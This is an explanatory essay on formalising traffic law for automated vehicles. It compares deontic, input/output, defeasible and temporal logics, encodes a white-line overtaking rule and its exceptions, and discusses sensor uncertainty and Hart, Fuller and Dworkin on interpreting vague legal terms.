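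*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) translates a system based on ranked worlds into constrained input/output logic, which shows that the two repairs are not entirely separate. It also follows Hansson in treating the input as settled, so the designer has to be as careful with the input as with ranked worlds. If the input includes "the car will overtake" merely because the planner has chosen to, the program discards the duty to stay while the car could still obey it.

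The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback of input/output logic. Obligations exist only as outputs, so it is unclear how to put them inside larger statements, such as "the other driver believes that I ought to give way". A car that only checks its own actions does not need such statements, but a software agent that negotiates contracts probably does.

### Letting one rule defeat another

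A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. Daniel Bonevac used such a conditional to resolve Chisholm's case. His conditional means roughly "if *p*, then normally *q*", and a program may conclude *q* from *p* only if it has no information to the contrary. Rules 1 and 2 support the conclusion that the car ought not to signal, while Rule 3 and the fact that the car has left support the conclusion that it ought to. Bonevac gives priority to the conclusion based on what happened, so the car ought to signal.

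This is the right instruction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is derived in the right way. When an agent breaks a duty, the duty still applies and has not been overridden or cancelled. On the white-line road, exception (f) can lift the duty if the cyclist is riding at 9 mph, but if the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, the car breaks the duty. A program that recorded "rule defeated" in both cases would hide the breach from the regulator.

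*A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) raises a similar difficulty for input/output logic. The logic's standard method drops the main duty after a violation, and the paper says that logicians need a mechanism to distinguish treating an event as a violation from treating it as an exception. Similarly, if the duty to stay had no conditions, a ranking of worlds would place a world in which a vehicle lawfully overtakes a slow cyclist below the best.

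Hatschka and colleagues distinguish exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules by encoding them differently. In their example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, and if it has one anyway, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea, however, may have a fence. Their program looks for the set of conclusions with the lowest total penalty. Leaving a duty out of that set normally incurs a penalty, which an exception removes. A contrary-to-duty rule adds a penalty when the agent has broken the main duty and the program does not conclude that the agent must make amends. The exception for seaside cottages must also disable the rule about colour, because otherwise the program would require a permitted fence to be white.

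Defeasible logics therefore suit legal rules with many exceptions, provided the designer does not also use exceptions to represent breaches. Encoding the exceptions in Schedule 9 this way is a separate task.

### Two kinds of permission

Even a logic that passes Chisholm's test covers little more than duties, which are only part of the law. In standard deontic logic, P*p* means only that no duty forbids *p*, which legal philosophers call *weak permission*. A *strong permission* exists when a norm expressly grants it, as exception (f) does. The difference matters when a permission conflicts with a duty. Exception (f) can lift the duty to stay behind the line, but the mere absence of another rule against crossing cannot.

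It is a theorem of standard deontic logic that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. Suppose a car has an outside screen that displays messages to pedestrians, and no legal provision mentions such screens. A program using this logic must report that the screen is permitted, even though nobody has decided this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a website storing people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. It suggests adding an operator that means "according to this legal system", so that a program can state that the system does not expressly permit, forbid or require something.

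The designer must still choose a default for actions that the law neither expressly permits nor forbids. A car that did only what the law expressly permits could hardly move, because few provisions grant permission to change gear or turn on the heating. However, a software agent that moves its client's money might reasonably ask for express permission before taking any new kind of action.

Some logics of action use "strong permission" in a different sense, in which an action is strongly permitted only if every way of performing it avoids a violation. Overtaking a slow cyclist is not strongly permitted in this sense, because the car could pass too closely. A designer who borrows code from a system based on a logic of action should check which meaning it uses.

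### Duties owed to somebody

The formula O*s* does not record to whom the duty is owed or who can change it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) argued that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal positions, and that each is one side of a relation between two parties.

| One party has | The other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A *claim* | A *duty* | The cyclist is entitled to reasonable care from whoever is responsible for the car's driving |
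| A *liberty* | No claim | The car may lawfully overtake a cyclist riding at 9 mph, who cannot insist that it waits |
| A *power* | A *liability* | A constable in uniform can direct the car across the line |
| An *immunity* | A *disability* | Another motorist who waves at the car to stop cannot create a legal duty to stop |

"Liability" here means being open to a change in one's legal position, and has nothing to do with paying damages.

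Suppose the cyclist, still riding at 12 mph, waves the car past. If the duty to stay behind the line were owed only to him, he could release the car from it, much as a buyer can release a seller from a promise to deliver. But the duty comes from traffic regulations that also protect oncoming drivers, so the car must stay. A program that contained only O*s* would not record who can waive the duty.

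Powers are just as important for software agents. A shopping agent may read hundreds of messages, but only some of the senders can give it binding instructions. If the agent treats every apparent instruction as creating a duty, it lets strangers impose duties they have no power to impose. In input/output logic, the designer can represent a power as authority to add or remove pairs, and require a check of that authority before the program changes its set of rules.

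Logicians have represented some of these relations by combining O with an operator for what somebody brings about, which allows finer distinctions than O alone. For example, a duty not to cause a collision is weaker than a duty to bring it about that no collision happens, because the stronger duty might require the car to protect the cyclist from other drivers as well. A standard version produces seven possible legal positions for one agent and one outcome.

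### What counts as crossing

The white-line rule also depends on categories such as "a pedal cycle" and "a crossing", whereas sensors measure only distances and speeds. A *constitutive rule* connects the measurements to the categories by stating that one thing counts as another in law. For example, a wheel passing the edge of the line might count as a crossing, and a person pushing a bicycle might not count as a cyclist.

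Classification rules, such as "a wheel over the edge counts as a crossing", impose no duties themselves. If a designer wrote this rule as an obligation, it would require the car to turn a touch of the line into a crossing. In input/output logic, the designer can keep a separate set of pairs for classification and feed their output to the pairs that impose duties.

Some agent designs already work this way. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a learning agent whose environment attaches labels to each state the agent reaches. Constitutive norms then determine whether those labels amount to a violation. If a court decides that touching the line isn't crossing it, the designer only has to change the classification, not the duty. But somebody still has to decide what the classification covers, because a formal logic cannot.

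### Deadlines

O*s* does not specify when the car has to stay either. An *achievement obligation* requires something to happen by a deadline, such as returning a borrowed car by noon. The borrower can return it at any time before then, and breaks the duty only by missing the deadline. A *maintenance obligation* requires something to remain true throughout a period. The duty to keep the line on the right is a maintenance obligation, and the car breaks it the first time it crosses the line unlawfully.

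A program that treats the duty to stay on the correct side of the line as a duty to be there by the end of the manoeuvre can miss the breach, because the car is back on the correct side after overtaking the cyclist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction in logics of action between *goal norms*, which concern the state an action leads to, and *process norms*, which also cover the states in between.

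A missed deadline ends some obligations but not others. Someone who misses the date for paying a fine usually still has to pay it, but signalling is pointless once the car has finished moving out. Each achievement obligation therefore needs a deadline, a note of whether the duty continues after it, and a link to any contrary-to-duty rule that applies if the deadline is missed.

### Does the choice of logic favour a theory of law?

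Input/output logic fits positivism most closely, since its set of pairs could be the source register itself. Nothing enters the output unless somebody has put a rule in the set, and the logic does not test whether the rule is good. A natural law theorist could still use it after removing wicked rules from the set. It suits Dworkin's principles less well, because a pair either applies or does not, while a principle has weight and can favour a decision without settling it.

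Axiom D rules out contradictory obligations, so it suits an interpretivist better than a positivist. Interpretivists try to read the law as a coherent whole, while positivists readily accept that a legislature can contradict itself by mistake. Ranked worlds are more neutral, since a natural law theorist could rank worlds by how just they are, and a positivist by how many enacted duties people break in them. Similarly, somebody using a defeasible logic must decide which rule is stronger, but could base that decision on a rule's source, its specificity or a moral principle.

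The American logician Alan Ross Anderson came closest to writing the sanction theory of law as a formula. He defined O*p* as □(¬*p* → *v*), where □ means "necessarily" and *v* originally meant something like "there is liability to a sanction". Hart's objection to Austin applies here, because if *v* means actual punishment, the formula implies that the car has no duty to stay on an empty road. If *v* means that officials would be entitled to punish the crossing, the definition relies on a legal notion it was supposed to explain.

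Legal realists have the least use for these systems, because predicting what a court will do means calculating a probability, which none of them does. A realist designer might still use such a logic to reproduce the arguments that courts accept.

Researchers have not agreed on a single logic for legal rules. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, note that researchers have tried both classical logic and special logics of norms, and list choosing a sufficiently expressive language among the unsolved problems. For the white-line car, constrained input/output logic with priorities between rules and a time attached to each duty seems a sensible place to start, because it still specifies what the car should do after a breach and its rules correspond to entries in the register. The table compares the basic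 form of each system, without further operators.

| Feature | Standard deontic logic | Ranked worlds | Constrained input/output logic | Defeasible deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties after a breach | No, contradiction | Yes, once the breach is settled | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting duties | No | No | Yes, keeps what is not in dispute | Yes, if one rule has priority |
| Breach distinct from exception | No | Only if the exception is part of the condition | Needs an added mechanism | Only if the designer writes them differently |
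| Permission | Weak only | Weak only | Weak and strong | Weak and strong |
| Claims, powers and immunities | No | No | Not built in | Not built in |
| Constitutive rules | No | No | As a separate set of pairs | As separate rules |
| Deadlines | No | No | No | No |
| Theory of law it suits best | Interpretivism, weakly | None | Positivism | None |

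## Encoding a road rule and its exceptions

A logic determines what follows from a set of rules, but someone has to translate the wording of Schedule 9 into those rules. Programmers have been translating statutes this way since the 1980s, and one of the best-known early attempts ran into the main difficulties.

### A nationality statute in Prolog

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time, either parent was a citizen or settled there. The program stored this as a conclusion with a list of conditions. To answer a query, it worked backwards from the conclusion, tried to establish each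 condition and prompted the user for missing facts.

The program handled exceptions through *negation as failure*: it treated a statement as false if it could not prove it. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country is presumed, "unless the contrary is shown", to meet the conditions for citizenship. The program concluded that the baby was a citizen unless it could prove otherwise, and dropped the conclusion if somebody added contrary evidence about the parents. This is how the presumption is meant to work, but the same technique could be dangerous in a car. If a programmer wrote "the car may cross unless the cyclist is faster than 10 mph", a car with a broken speed sensor could cross because it could not prove that the cyclist was fast.

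Philip Leith objected in the same year that statutory rules have no clear meaning apart from what lawyers and courts make of them, so a program of this kind captures only its programmers' reading. The program contained the Act but not the case law on it, and it left vague conditions for the user to judge. The Act mostly defines who is a citizen, and nobody can breach a definition, so the program did not need to represent obligations. A program for the white-line rule does, because a car can breach that rule.

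### The white line as ten rules

Defeasible deontic logic adds what the nationality program lacked, namely operators for prohibition and permission and an explicit ranking of rules. Paragraph 9 of Schedule 9 then becomes one general prohibition and nine permissions, because the English exception for trial scooters needs a rule of its own:

```
line: solid_line => [F] cross
a:  entering_premises_or_road & safe & necessary => [P] cross
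b:  passing_stationary_vehicle & safe & necessary => [P] cross
c:  outside_drivers_control & safe & necessary => [P] cross
d:  avoiding_accident & safe & necessary => [P] cross
e:  passing_works_vehicle & in_use & rear_sign
      & works_max_10 & safe & necessary => [P] cross
f:  passing_cycle & cycle_max_10 & safe & necessary => [P] cross
f2: in_england & passing_trial_scooter
      & scooter_max_10 & safe & necessary => [P] cross
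g:  passing_horse & horse_max_10 & safe & necessary => [P] cross
h:  officers_direction & safe & necessary => [P] cross

a, b, c, d, e, f, f2, g, h >> line
```

Here `&` means "and", `=>` means "normally implies", `[F]` forbids and `[P]` permits. The last line gives each permission priority over the prohibition. The program that applies the rules, called a reasoner, accepts a conclusion when the facts satisfy at least one rule that supports it and every satisfied rule for the opposite conclusion is overridden by a stronger satisfied rule.

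In variant A, the broken-down van, the facts are `solid_line`, `passing_stationary_vehicle`, `safe` and `necessary`.

1. The facts satisfy `line`, which supports `[F] cross`.
2. They also satisfy `b`, which supports `[P] cross`.
3. These conclusions conflict, and `b` has priority over `line`.
4. The reasoner concludes `[P] cross`, so the car may pass the van.

In variant B the cyclist is riding at 12 mph. Crossing would again be safe and necessary, so only the speed matters. The facts are `solid_line`, `passing_cycle`, `safe` and `necessary`.

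1. The facts satisfy `line`, which supports `[F] cross`.
2. Rule `f` also needs `cycle_max_10`, which is not among the facts, and the facts satisfy no other permission.
3. Nothing opposes the prohibition, so the reasoner concludes `[F] cross`.

If the speed sensor breaks, `cycle_max_10` is missing and the prohibition stands. This is cautious, because the exception applies only if the car has established that the cyclist is slow. If the car crosses anyway in variant B, `[F] cross` still holds, so the log shows a breach rather than an exception.

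The speed limits for works vehicles, cycles and horses have separate names so that each can be changed independently. A programmer might instead define a single condition, `max_10`, and use it for all three. If ministers later raised the limit for cycles to 12 mph, changing that definition would also let cars overtake horses and works vehicles travelling at up to 12 mph.

A faithful encoding can also leave the car stuck. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a French version of variant A, in which a car meets a stopped lorry beside a continuous line. According to the paper, French law forbids the car to cross the line, although a police officer might well tell a human driver to cross. A robotic car that followed the rule would wait until the lorry left. The paper proposes relaxing the rule in such cases. That may be sensible,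 but adding rule `b` to the French encoding would change the law rather than translate it.

### From a speed reading to a fact

The reasoner must be given `cycle_max_10` as true or false, but a sensor supplies only an estimate of the speed. Suppose the car measures the cyclist's speed as 9.8 mph, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 mph. The 10 mph limit is 0.2 mph, or 0.4 standard deviations, above the reading. If the car has no other information about the speed, there is about a 66% chance that the cyclist is within the limit.

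| Measured speed | Chance that the true speed is 10 mph or less |
|---|---|
| 8.8 mph | 99% |
| 9.2 mph | 95% |
| 9.8 mph | 66% |
| 10.0 mph | 50% |
| 10.4 mph | 21% |
| 12.0 mph | 0.003% |

The car's software has to convert these percentages into "true" or "false", so its programmer sets a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the car accepts any reading up to 10 mph, and it will be wrong about a third of the time when the reading is 9.8 mph. With a threshold of 95%, it accepts readings only up to about 9.2 mph and will stay behind some cyclists it could lawfully pass.

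Schedule 9 sets no threshold for how sure a driver must be, because its limit concerns the cyclist's actual speed. The standards of proof in English courts do not supply one either, because they distribute the risk of error between two parties after the event rather than guide a driver before acting. The civil standard, the balance of probabilities, would suggest 50%, and the criminal standard demands much more of the prosecution. An engineer who picks a number alone is deciding how many unlawful crossings a whole fleet will make. It would be better for the maker to propose the number and the regulator to approve it, particularly since the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* already makes legality depend on an acceptable level of risk.

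Averaging more readings can help. The average of four independent readings has half the standard deviation of a single reading, so an average of 9.8 mph gives a 79% chance instead of 66%, and sixteen readings give 95%. This works only if the errors are independent. Averaging does not correct a badly calibrated sensor that always reads 0.3 mph too low.

Uncertainty also accumulates across conditions. If the car calculates a 95% probability that the obstacle is a pedal cycle, that its speed meets the rule's requirement, and that the road is clear, and these probabilities are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is only about 86%. A program that checks each condition separately against a 95% threshold would still permit the crossing.

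Some errors cannot be expressed as a standard deviation. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues, in the workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues, distinguish random variation from missing information and from factors that the designer never considered. For example, if a designer calculated stopping distances without taking the weather into account, the car's calculations would be wrong on every wet road, with no indication that they were uncertain.

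### Overtaking in Queensland

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues tested a larger encoding in the same logic. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* covers the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 bans overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Its encoding has the same structure as the white-line rules, with a general prohibition, a permission that depends on both conditions, and a priority for the permission over the prohibition.

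The team encoded each rule by hand. They divided it into basic true-or-false statements, such as "the driver can safely overtake the vehicle", and then identified which words imposed a duty or granted a permission. Next, they arranged the statements into if-then form and wrote the result in defeasible deontic logic. A reasoner called Turnip applied the encoded rules.

Vague terms such as "clear view" and "safely" remained as labels in the rules. To decide whether a label applied, the system ran queries on a database describing the car's behaviour and surroundings, using formulas from traffic research. There were 694 queries. The method gives definite answers, but it puts much of the legal content in the queries, where a lawyer is unlikely to look. For example, the encoded rule contains only a condition about overtaking safely, and the queries define the safe distance.

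The system checked each manoeuvre every 0.05 seconds and classed the whole manoeuvre as illegal if any check failed. One 11.1-second manoeuvre passed all but one of its 222 checks but was classed as illegal because, at the 118th, the car had not kept a safe distance from an approaching vehicle. This rule fits a duty that a driver must observe throughout, but it makes the verdict sensitive to noise. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 20% of lawful manoeuvres of that length would fail.

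For the test, the team created 40 overtaking manoeuvres in a driving simulator, five for each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to the system's threshold. For example, if the system calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a distance of 9 or 11 metres was borderline, and 1 or 20 metres was clear. Eight driving instructors and 24 other licensed drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres and judged whether they were legal.

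| Manoeuvres | Judgments | Disagreements with the system | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 27 | 83% |
| Borderline | 240 | 95 | 60% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues report average agreement of 85% and 59%. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so people and the system agreed on the borderline cases only slightly more often than chance. The team reasonably takes this as a sign that those cases really were borderline, but it also means that those cases provide little evidence that the system's thresholds are right.

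Even the clear cases show only that the system agreed with drivers. Some participants, including instructors, marked a manoeuvre as illegal because the car passed on the left, which Queensland law allows in some circumstances. The system may therefore have been right where participants disagreed with it, or wrong where they agreed. In a companion paper in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, the team points out that only Australian courts can interpret the law authoritatively, so there were no authoritative answers to check the system against. Traffic lawyers would have been a better comparison than drivers, although their interpretations would not have been authoritative either.

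### Rules about the order of events

The white-line encoding describes a single moment. Many road rules also concern what must happen before or after something else, and *linear temporal logic* can express this. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, reproduce a formula from earlier work for rule 171 of the Highway Code. The rule requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign, and then to wait for a safe gap before moving off:

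exists(ST, JC) → □ (stop(AV, JC) U (exists(SG, JC) ∧ (exists(SG, JC) U enter(AV, JC))))

- ST is a stop sign, JC the junction, AV the automated vehicle and SG a safe gap.
- exists(ST, JC) means that there is a stop sign at the junction, and exists(SG, JC) that there is a safe gap.
- stop(AV, JC) and enter(AV, JC) mean that the car stops at the junction or enters it.
- → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".
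- □ means "always", so what follows must hold at every moment from now on.
- U means "until". *p* U *q* is true if *q* holds at some moment and *p* holds at every moment before that.

In words, if there is a stop sign, the car always stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters.

The formula does not quite match the rule. *p* U *q* is also true when *q* holds immediately, even if *p* never holds. A car that arrives when there is already a safe gap can therefore drive through the stop sign without breaching this part of the formula, although rule 171 requires it to stop. Adding ¬enter(AV, JC) U stop(AV, JC), meaning that the car does not enter until it has stopped, would fix this. A reader who knew the rule but not the definition of U would probably miss the problem.

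Linear temporal logic also treats "safe gap" as a label with no spatial content. Schwammberger and Alves therefore use a spatial logic in which a formula can state, for example, that there is free space directly in front of a car. Their model of the road has no pavements, so it represents a pedestrian who is about to cross as a fixed object occupying the full width of the road.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes work by Albert Rizaldi and colleagues, who wrote the overtaking provisions of the German road traffic regulations in linear temporal logic. They verified their implementation with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Such a proof can establish that monitoring software does exactly what a formula requires, but not that the formula matches the law, so a verified monitor for the stop-sign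 formula would still accept cars that never stopped.

Westhofen and colleagues studied this gap between the legal meaning and the one the machine uses, which they call the *congruence problem*. Working with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they examined more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. This required over 600 terms. They assumed that the car's sensors could recognise about half of these directly, and used that half to define the others. They could completely formalise only 62% of the 111 rules, because the rest relied on terms they could define only in part or not at all.

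The team treats such terms more carefully than a single definition would. German drivers must "generally" keep far enough from the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly, and nobody can list every exception covered by "generally". The team wrote one test for definite compliance and another for definite violation. In their example, the violation test applies only above 10 metres per second and outside convoys. A car that follows closely at 5 metres per second as a queue moves off meets neither test. The Queensland system would have had to choose between compliance and violation, but this system returns no verdict, and a lawyer can look at the case.

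### Rules that lawyers can read

Collenette and colleagues took a simpler approach and wrote the Highway Code as 313 Prolog rules. Each rule lists a driving context, the car's beliefs about the road, its intentions and the resulting actions. The program selects every rule whose conditions match the situation the car reports, and labels each action "must" or "should", following the Code's wording. When visibility is seriously reduced, for example, it returns "must" for using headlights and "should" for using fog lights. The car's own software then decides what to do.

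Anyone can compare these rules with the Code one by one. To make this easier, the team kept rules that repeat each other. But they did not check whether rules conflict. They noticed that directions from police officers override temporary signs, which override permanent ones, but did not build this ranking into the program. Because the program is based on the Code, it also has the Code's gaps, such as the exceptions missing from rule 129.

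*Logical English* is a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, so the rules themselves are readable. Exception (f) might be written as "a vehicle can cross the line if the vehicle is passing a pedal cycle and the speed of the pedal cycle is at most 10 mph and crossing is safe and crossing is necessary." Here "can" always means "has permission to". In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) used this language for the Highway Code's rules on junctions and connected it to a simulation with three roads and two junctions. Simulated vehicles query the rules before they act, and the system can explain each answer in English. Separate monitoring programs record possible violations, and other programs then decide whether an exception applied or a penalty is due.

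A lawyer could check the sentence about the cyclist against Schedule 9 without learning any logic, which is an advantage over the stop-sign formula. But Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the car's report of its situation is true, so neither system handles a reading of 9.8 mph that might be wrong.

### Translation by language model

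All these projects relied on people to translate the rules, which is slow and inconsistent. The Queensland team cites a study in which several coders encoded the same legislation very differently, but a shared naming convention brought their versions much closer. A language model could draft the ten white-line rules in seconds, but the draft could misstate the law even if it ran without errors.

People make such mistakes too. Queensland's rule 141 allows drivers to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so. The team's published encoding also requires the driver to pass in a marked lane, apparently because somebody reused a condition from another exception. A car following this encoding would wait behind a broken-down van on a road without marked lanes, where the law would let it pass.

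The share of rules that a model translates correctly is therefore not enough to judge its drafts. If a model gets 98% of individual rules right and its errors are independent, it would get all ten white-line rules right only 82% of the time. Errors also vary in severity. Omitting exception (g) would delay a few cars behind horses, whereas omitting `safe` from exception (f) could kill somebody.

Testers can instead compare the encodings' results. The white-line rules contain 19 conditions, each true or false, which gives 524,288 combinations. A computer can run a model's draft and a lawyer-approved version on all of them and list the ones where the results differ. A lawyer then need only read a sample of the differences. This would have exposed the marked-lane mistake, unless the lawyer-approved version shared it. If both versions were based on rule 129, though, they would agree on every combination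 even though both lacked the exception for avoiding an accident.

### Choosing a notation

In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke assess ways of formalising traffic rules by expressiveness, decidability (whether a computer can always reach an answer), scalability and adaptability. A car maker also needs a result that lawyers can check. The ratings below are judgments based on how each method works, not measurements.

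| Method | Fidelity to the text | Speed | Ease of amendment | Readability for lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog | Good for definitions; duties and breaches need extra labels | Fast for small sets of rules | Easy, but a new exception may mean editing the general rule | Moderate |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Good for a rule with listed exceptions; poor for sequences | Fast; time grows in proportion to the number of rules in the basic form | Easy: add a rule and a priority | Moderate |
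| Temporal logic | Good for sequences; exceptions make formulas long | Fast once compiled, but compiling long formulas can be slow | Harder: the formula changes, and any Isabelle proof may need redoing | Poor |
| Logical English | As for Prolog | As for Prolog, after translation | As for Prolog | Good |

Speed is unlikely to determine the choice of notation, because working out whether a gap is safe takes far more computation than applying ten rules. Defeasible deontic logic seems best for the master version of the white-line rule, since each of its rules corresponds to an entry in Schedule 9 and a new exception can be added without changing the others. The maker could generate an English version for lawyers to check and use temporal formulas for rules about stopping and signalling. In all these notations, though, `safe` and `necessary` are still only undefined names, and all nine permissions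 depend on them.

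## Interpreting vague terms and hard cases

A program can apply the ten white-line rules only after someone has decided which situations count as "safe", "necessary" or "stationary". Suppose the cyclist in variant B stops for three seconds to fasten his helmet. He might now count as a stationary vehicle, which the car may pass under exception (b), or he might still count as a cyclist travelling at 12 mph who has only paused. Legal philosophers disagree about how to answer such questions, and about whether an answer exists before a court gives one.

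### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a *core* of settled meaning, without which nobody could communicate a rule, and a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. He later called this uncertainty *open texture*. Careful drafting reduces it but cannot remove it, because lawmakers do not foresee every situation and have not decided what they would want in the ones they miss. For example, when trial electric scooters appeared on English roads, ministers had to amend Schedule 9 before drivers could pass them in the same way as slow bicycles.

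Deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra. The program can deduce that the car may pass a stationary vehicle if passing is safe and necessary, but not that the paused cyclist counts as a stationary vehicle. Hart wrote that facts do not come with legal labels attached, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether a word covers them. In court the judge decides, and on Hart's account has *discretion* to choose between the open alternatives in light of social aims. Each decision settles part of the penumbra for later cases.

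### A truck on a pedestal

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a Second World War truck in perfect working order that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, yet it is not obvious that the rule keeps it out. The example challenges the idea that language alone can fix a core. Fuller did not dispute the penumbra, as Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park*.

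Fuller thought an ordinary car was an easy case for a different reason. The rule might be meant to preserve quiet or protect pedestrians, but a noisy car defeats both purposes, so readers apply the rule without noticing that they have considered its purpose. He also objected that people usually have to interpret a sentence or a whole page, and rarely a single word.

Fuller's other example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At 3 a.m. an officer arrests two people: a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the man has been unfaithful to the law, and evidently thinks not. A machine that applied the statute with a perfect sleep detector would fine the wrong person. A car that took "stationary" to mean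 a wheel speed of zero could make the same mistake with the paused cyclist.

However, purposes can be as uncertain as words. If the park rule is meant to protect quiet, there is no reason to exclude a silent electric motorbike, but if it is meant to protect pedestrians, there is. An interpreter who can choose the purpose has nearly as much freedom as Hart's judge.

### The murdering heir

In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that left Elmer most of his property. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for heirs who commit murder. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court still refused to let Elmer inherit, relying largely on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. A dissenting judge argued that the legislature had set the rules for making and revoking wills, and that the court had no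 power to add to Elmer's punishment.

Ronald Dworkin used this case to argue against Hart. No word in the statute was vague as applied to Elmer, so the dispute was not about a penumbra. The case also fitted Dworkin's observation that judges in hard cases argue about existing law. He concluded that law contains *principles* as well as rules. A valid rule settles any case it covers, but a principle can be outweighed and still be a principle. For example, the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs survives even though the law lets a trespasser who occupies land for long enough become its owner. Dworkin argued that Hart's rule of recognition could not identify such principles, because their standing comes from lawyers' sense of what is appropriate rather than from enactment.

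Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sets out the procedure that Dworkin later gave his ideal judge, whom he named Hercules:

1. Hercules lists possible interpretations of the law that would decide the case.
2. He tests their *fit*, discarding any that conflict with most of the important precedents or that state no principle of justice.
3. He widens the test to the rest of the legal system.
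4. He chooses the surviving interpretation that best *justifies* the law, meaning the one that shows the whole record in its best moral light.

A literal reading of the statute on wills fits its text better than a reading that bars murderers from inheriting from their victims. But the second reading is easier to justify and fits the surrounding law better, since New York's courts would not let a murderer collect on the victim's life insurance.

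Dworkin held that even hard cases like this almost always have a right answer, although lawyers may never agree on it. Caputo notes that Dworkin also conceded that each judge has their own conception of the law and often decides by feel. Knowing that a right answer exists therefore does little to help an auditor check a machine's answer.

The dispute still affects the design. If Hart is correct, the law may contain no answer about the status of the paused cyclist for a program to find, and the choice belongs to a person with authority. If Dworkin is correct, the program's answer could be right or wrong before any court rules, so it makes sense to estimate the probability that it is right.

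### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theories

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that judges need principles as ambitious as Dworkin's. On his account, lawyers reason by analogy, comparing a new case with decided ones and stating a narrow principle that explains why the cases should be treated alike. People who disagree about justice can still agree on an outcome and on a modest reason for it. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both accept that Elmer should not inherit.

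Sunstein also thinks abstract principles constrain judges too little. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a woman by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein faults Holmes for not testing that very general principle against narrower ones that also explained the earlier cases.

Analogy is difficult because any two things resemble each other in countless ways and differ in countless others. Someone has to decide which similarities matter, and the cases alone can't show this. Sunstein accepts that analogy needs some theory to guide it, but he still gives priority to considered judgments about particular cases. His view is therefore closer to Dworkin's than their examples suggest.

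### Four readings of one cyclist

At 12 mph, the cyclist is outside exception (f) on a *textual* reading, because 12 is more than 10.

A numerical limit spares drivers from calculating the danger of each pass, as Raz's account of authority implies. Stretching the limit from 10 mph to 12 would defeat that purpose, even though the added danger is small. If the car travels at 30 mph and has to gain 30 metres on the cyclist, passing him takes about 3.4 seconds and 45 metres when he rides at 10 mph, and 3.7 seconds and 50 metres when he rides at 12. A *purposive* reader might let the car pass because the difference is so small, but the same argument would then be available for 14 mph.

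A *principled* reading in Dworkin's manner must fit the text, and no plausible account of the text makes 12 mph "no more than 10". A strong enough principle can prevail over clear words, as *Riggs* shows, but saving a passenger a few minutes is a much weaker reason than stopping a murderer from inheriting. An *analogical* reader would find many cases in which courts apply speed limits exactly as written. All four readings therefore keep the car behind the cyclist.

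The readings differ when the cyclist stops for three seconds. British traffic law generally treats a bicycle as a vehicle, and his is not moving, so on a textual reading exception (b) applies if crossing is also safe and necessary. A purposive reader would say that it does not apply, because the exception exists to stop an obstacle from blocking the road indefinitely, and this cyclist will soon move off, possibly while the car is beside him. A principled reader would probably agree, because it makes little sense to allow overtaking during a brief pause when the same rules forbid passing the same cyclist a moment later.

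To reason by analogy, suppose courts have held in two cases that exception (b) covered a parked delivery van but not a car queuing at temporary traffic lights. If their reason was that the car would move off by itself, the cyclist resembles the car.

| Reading | Riding at 12 mph | Stopped for three seconds | Off the bicycle, mending a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | Stay behind | May pass, if necessary | May pass |
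| Purposive | Stay behind | Wait | May pass |
| Principled | Stay behind | Probably wait | May pass |
| Analogical | Stay behind | Wait, on these precedents | May pass |

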